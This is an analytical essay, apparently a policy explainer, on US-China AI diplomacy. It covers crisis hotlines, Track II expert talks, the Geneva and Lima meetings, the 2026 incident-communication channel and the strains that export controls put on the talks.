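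A crisis channel could help most in the first few hours. Beijing could tell Washington that nobody had ordered an attack and that it had put its other batteries under manual control. Washington could give the route of its rescue flight. But a government that had fired on purpose might send the same reassurance, so the Americans would look for actions that matched it, such as switching off radars. Beijing also could not pass on what it had not yet discovered about its own weapon, and a hasty, mistaken explanation would make its later messages harder to believe.

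Edelman thinks leaders may have more time than they fear. Fifteen years ago, officials worried that cyberattacks would force them to make every decision at network speed, but the United States has mostly been able to respond when and where it chooses. A president could probably wait some hours for an answer about a downed plane, though pilots in the area could not.

Edelman also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. He mentioned Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes a recent case reported by CNN, which cited four anonymous sources. American forces had reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because intelligence indicated that it was carrying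 parts related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war".

A rule requiring human control would not have prevented this error, because people were already making the decisions. A hotline would have helped only if Washington had been willing to ask Beijing about the cargo and believe the reply. The safeguard that worked was a check inside the American government, which is a reason to extend Hass's demand for testing beyond weapons to the software that analysts use.

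### Would Beijing answer?

Washington and Beijing already have hotlines, but Beijing has often not used them when Washington most wanted to talk. On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, according to AFP's *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023). A Chinese military spokesman said the Americans had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation (The Washington Times, 2023). Beijing insisted that the balloon was civilian.

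*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) shows that this was no exception. After American aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001, after an American intelligence plane and a Chinese fighter collided, China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. American defence leaders also failed to reach their counterparts during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

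Freeman and McFarland give several reasons. Their title refers to a Chinese belief that crisis channels encourage American forces to take risks near China, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. And Chinese officials do not talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. This delay is especially problematic in an AI incident, because Beijing might reply too late even if it wanted to calm things down.

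But Beijing does sometimes answer crisis calls. In autumn 2020, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, used the defence telephone link to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the election. Freeman and McFarland note that Beijing thought American military action might be imminent. By that logic, Beijing might take a call about Edelman's downed plane if it feared retaliation, but ignore it if it had already decided to blame Washington.

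They also pass on risk analyst Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text-based hotline. A junior official could confirm that a message had arrived without making a formal reply, and leaders would have time to read it carefully. Washington could then explain itself even when nobody in Beijing is allowed to talk. But if the weapon that misfired were Chinese, the Americans would need an explanation from Beijing, and the hotline would not get them one.

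### Chan's proposals and a channel for AI incidents

When Hass asked Chan in May 2026 what the two countries could do, Chan focused on terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, a threat that Treasury officials had already said Trump and Xi would discuss. Hass's 2024 proposals dealt largely with what the two governments might do to each other. Focusing on a common enemy makes cooperation easier but leaves the military danger for other talks.

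Chan proposed nonbinding guidelines for releasing advanced models, covering help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Without common standards, he argued, an attacker will use whichever country's model is least restrictive. The guidelines would be less effective for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. He also wanted the governments to share limited information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts people tried and their apparent aims. He proposed an emergency hotline through which the two sides could exchange facts during an AI-enabled attack, clarify who was responsible and perhaps coordinate a response.

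Elmgren and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe such a channel in more detail in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They would reserve urgent alerts for a sudden event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and endangers life or property badly enough to need a large-scale response. Their examples include someone stealing and spreading a powerful model's weights, and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

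They designed much of the channel in response to past unanswered calls. They would place it in civilian agencies, because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military links. On the American side, the State Department could run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, its lead AI regulator. Staff would exchange routine information between emergencies so that each side knew whom to contact and how. Participation would be voluntary and commit neither government to anything beyond communication.

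Chan wants a hotline to clarify who was behind an attack, while Elmgren and Koh would limit theirs to technical facts and exclude attribution and intelligence. Their version gives Beijing less reason to stay silent, since answering would not amount to an admission. But it would leave out who carried out the attack, which is often what a government most wants to know.

Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By mid-November, they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

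Even a well-designed civilian channel might not cover Edelman's downed plane. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks in which the two countries would define AI incidents, agree on how to report them and review them afterwards. For military AI in the physical world, however, they would adapt existing defence channels, including the defence telephone link. China refused Austin's call on that link in 2023, and Elmgren and Koh say a call on it requires 48 hours' notice.

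## Why does he want talks to continue, and what have they achieved?

Hass wants the talks to continue because, in his experience, they produce results in bursts. By July 2026 he had been meeting unofficially with Chinese experts on AI for seven years. He said on Brookings' podcast from Geneva that progress had been "very jagged", with a sudden step forward after some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. He thought people should allow for the same pattern in official talks. This is a reasonable argument against giving up after one bad meeting, but it could also be used to excuse any failure, because it is hard to tell whether a dialogue that has produced nothing ever will. Hass's case therefore depends on what the talks have produced so far.

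### Seven years of unofficial talks

The unofficial talks grew out of a July 2019 conference in Beijing, where Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held a session on governing AI. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, described what followed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion that Hass moderated. Brookings asked the centre's chair, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security. They held the first round that October and had completed 11 by January 2025, meeting in third countries or, during the pandemic, online.

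Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who wrote one of the 2024 articles with Hass, had by then led the American delegation for about two years. His colleagues included Chris Meserole, an AI specialist who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Xiao's team included Dong Ting, who studies technology and security, and Lu Chuanying, a cyberspace specialist. The Minderoo Foundation, the charity of Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, pays for the talks and also supports Brookings. Hass therefore has some institutional interest in the dialogue's reputation, although Kahl stressed at the event that Brookings is independent of its donors.

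Meserole said the founders worried about an arms race in which each country built up military AI because it saw the other doing so. They also worried that, with so little contact between the two countries, a misunderstanding could lead to a conflict neither wanted. He said they began with two countries instead of the whole world because the norms against spreading nuclear weapons took shape between the superpowers first and then reached everyone else.

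Many governments would prefer a global body, and Edelman told Hass in Geneva that he kept hearing calls for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He found the idea powerful but doubted that an international organisation could keep up when national governments already struggle to. He also pointed out that private companies developed AI, so no group of states controls it as states control nuclear weapons. This is also a problem for talks between Washington and Beijing, since neither government builds the most advanced models itself.

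Xiao said the experts had examined how AI systems identify targets, whether their use complies with international law, and how to make their training data and software safe. They also looked for ways to reduce risk at different stages. She thought they had built mutual understanding and trust, but admitted that tension between the two governments had made progress difficult and limited.

The most tangible result is a glossary of AI terms, which the two institutions published in August 2024. The participants had found early on that, without shared definitions, they could not be sure what the other side meant. The glossary compares how the two governments define the same terms, so readers can see where they only appear to agree.

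Autonomous weapons illustrate the problem. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China described lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly. One of its criteria was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone that picks and attacks its own targets but has an off switch would meet the American definition but not the Chinese one. The two governments could promise to ban "autonomous weapons" and still disagree about whether either of them had any. A glossary would let negotiators discover that disagreement before they sign something, though it couldn't settle it.

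### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The Biden administration held one official AI meeting with China, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies.

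The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Both governments called the discussion constructive, but they announced no agreement, and they did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Hass told Edelman that the meeting was "shambolic". He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, saying the two delegations arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they could achieve. He was not in the room, but the two governments' accounts support him. The choice of delegates also suggests a mismatch, because the American leaders specialised in technology, while Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States. Webster and Hass had warned of such an exchange of complaints four months earlier.

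Better preparation might not have been enough, however. Beijing knew that Washington would not discuss lifting export controls and complained about them anyway. If Chinese officials came mainly to make that complaint, the two sides disagreed about the purpose of the talks, and more work on the agenda would not have hidden that disagreement for long.

### Did the experts bring about the Lima statement?

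Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said at the Brookings event in January 2025 that the unofficial talks had revealed agreement on this aim, and that the participants were proud to see the two presidents endorse it. Forrest told the audience that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

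The order of events is consistent with these claims. The experts had been meeting for five years, and they published their glossary three months before Lima. Hass had publicly recommended such a statement in January 2024. But the US government had already adopted the principle separately. The Pentagon committed to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

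China's agreement to a joint statement was new in Lima, so the experts' influence on Beijing matters most. Fu Ying's career in the foreign ministry makes such influence plausible. Proof would have to come from inside the Chinese government, for instance from an official who could say that the experts' work had changed the advice Xi received. Kahl and Forrest offered no such evidence when they introduced the event. Biden's officials were also dealing with Beijing directly, and Jake Sullivan had spent three days there in August 2024.

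It is more plausible that the experts made agreement easier than that they caused it. Before Lima, Chinese specialists had spent years hearing what Americans meant by human control and how far they would go. If they passed this on, Chinese officials would have had less reason to fear a trap in the wording.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves each country free to use AI in the warning systems and intelligence analysis that would inform a leader's decision.

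### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it.

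On the July podcast, Hass reasoned that the leaders would not have drawn so much attention to AI unless they wanted something to show when they met again in September. He said officials should use the time to agree on an agenda and on what they expected from the talks before they began, to avoid repeating the mistake of 2024.

His forecast was right. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two governments had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's state visit to the United States went ahead from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, including a standing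 AI dialogue, another exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The two governments also described the agreement in almost the same words, which they had failed to do when they announced their earlier talks in 2023. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ mainly in two places. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where Beijing wrote AI, and it expected the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. The close match suggests that officials had done some of the preparation Hass wanted, although it is easy to agree on a sentence about exchanging views on "risks and benefits".

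What has happened since is less clear. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the China–US AI dialogue hold its first meeting?"). The reporter evidently did not count the September session as a first meeting. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Both subjects were on Hass's lists in 2024.

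The leaders met on 19 November. No announcement of a separate November session of the dialogue had appeared by early December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may regard the discussion in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

Bessent did report one result from Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might require only that a person order the operation, after which drones could choose the targets. Bessent later used the narrower version again, saying that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement.

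Even the narrower version goes beyond the Lima agreement, because it is not limited to nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new agreement will work. Its main American spokesman also describes it in two different ways, which is the kind of problem the experts wrote their glossary to prevent.

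### What is the incident channel?

On 23 November, Brookings held an online event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about the official dialogue and the communication channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September. The channel is between the two governments and is separate from Brookings' talks with Tsinghua. Brookings called it an "emergency incident communication channel" in the event announcement, but the governments described it only as a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

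Bessent has given the fullest public description of the channel's purpose. He said it would let the two governments alert each other directly to serious incidents, and EconoTimes reported that he wanted each side to be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. This is closer to Elmgren and Koh's proposed technical alert system than to Chan's hotline for identifying who was behind an attack. The governments have not published a definition of a serious incident or said that the channel is working.

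It is also separate from the military links that would matter if an AI-assisted weapon shot down a plane. According to Xinhua's list of results, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Hass has argued for both kinds of channel, and both had been promised by December 2026.

### Can unofficial experts achieve anything?

Experts in Track II talks cannot commit their governments to anything. Hass told Edelman that he had heard scepticism about such talks both in government and since leaving it, and asked how Edelman would answer it.

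Edelman replied that the lack of authority is useful because experts can try out an idea and, if it proves embarrassing, both governments can deny any connection with it. Officials also don't have time to spend a hundred hours in discussion or write fifty pages on every detail of a problem, so they rely on outsiders to do it. He compared the talks to a United Nations group on cybersecurity that he had taken part in, where experts proposed common understandings that governments were free to adopt or ignore. He hoped that unofficial experts contribute better ideas than would otherwise be available, but did not claim that they have better access than diplomats.

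This is a fair defence of the talks, but it makes their value hard to measure. If governments can always deny that an idea came from the experts, the experts will struggle to show that it did, as in the dispute over Lima. The two teams may also differ in how freely they can speak. A Chinese scholar at a centre that a former vice foreign minister chaired has reason to stay close to official policy. That makes the scholar a better guide to what Beijing thinks, but perhaps a less likely source of new ideas.

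### Does Beijing want talks or chips?

A more serious objection is that Beijing may use AI talks to seek relief from export controls. It brought up American restrictions in Geneva, and the new dialogue gives it a better chance to do so because trade negotiators are running it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the May 2026 summit, predicted that the talks would lean toward trade and cover export controls alongside the governance of AI models, an outcome Webster and Hass had wanted to avoid.

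American policy since then suggests the danger is manageable. Washington tightened its chip controls again three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The meeting took place anyway, and Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy. Washington's largest concession, allowing H200 sales, came five months before the leaders agreed to the dialogue. So far, Beijing has kept talking about AI without getting relief from the controls in return.

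Beijing may still expect a reward later, and a future president may be more willing to offer one to keep the talks going. Hass's best reply is that refusing to talk would not remove the pressure, because Chinese officials can ask for chips in any trade negotiation. American negotiators can refuse that request and still discuss how to test AI models.

Washington's own commitment is also in doubt. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. In Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A dialogue suits a president with those views because it commits him to very little. Both governments could cite it as a sign of responsibility without changing how they build or use AI. Hass can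 reply that the warning channel would be useful even if the two governments never agreed on a single limit, though only once someone is there to respond to the warnings.

As the Fudan analysis notes, leaving the dialogue to trade officials has one practical advantage, because they meet often and their channel has been fairly stable. But it also ties the AI talks to the state of the trade relationship. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with their tariff truce still unsettled. If they quarrel over tariffs there, the officials who would have to break off the trade talks also run the AI dialogue.
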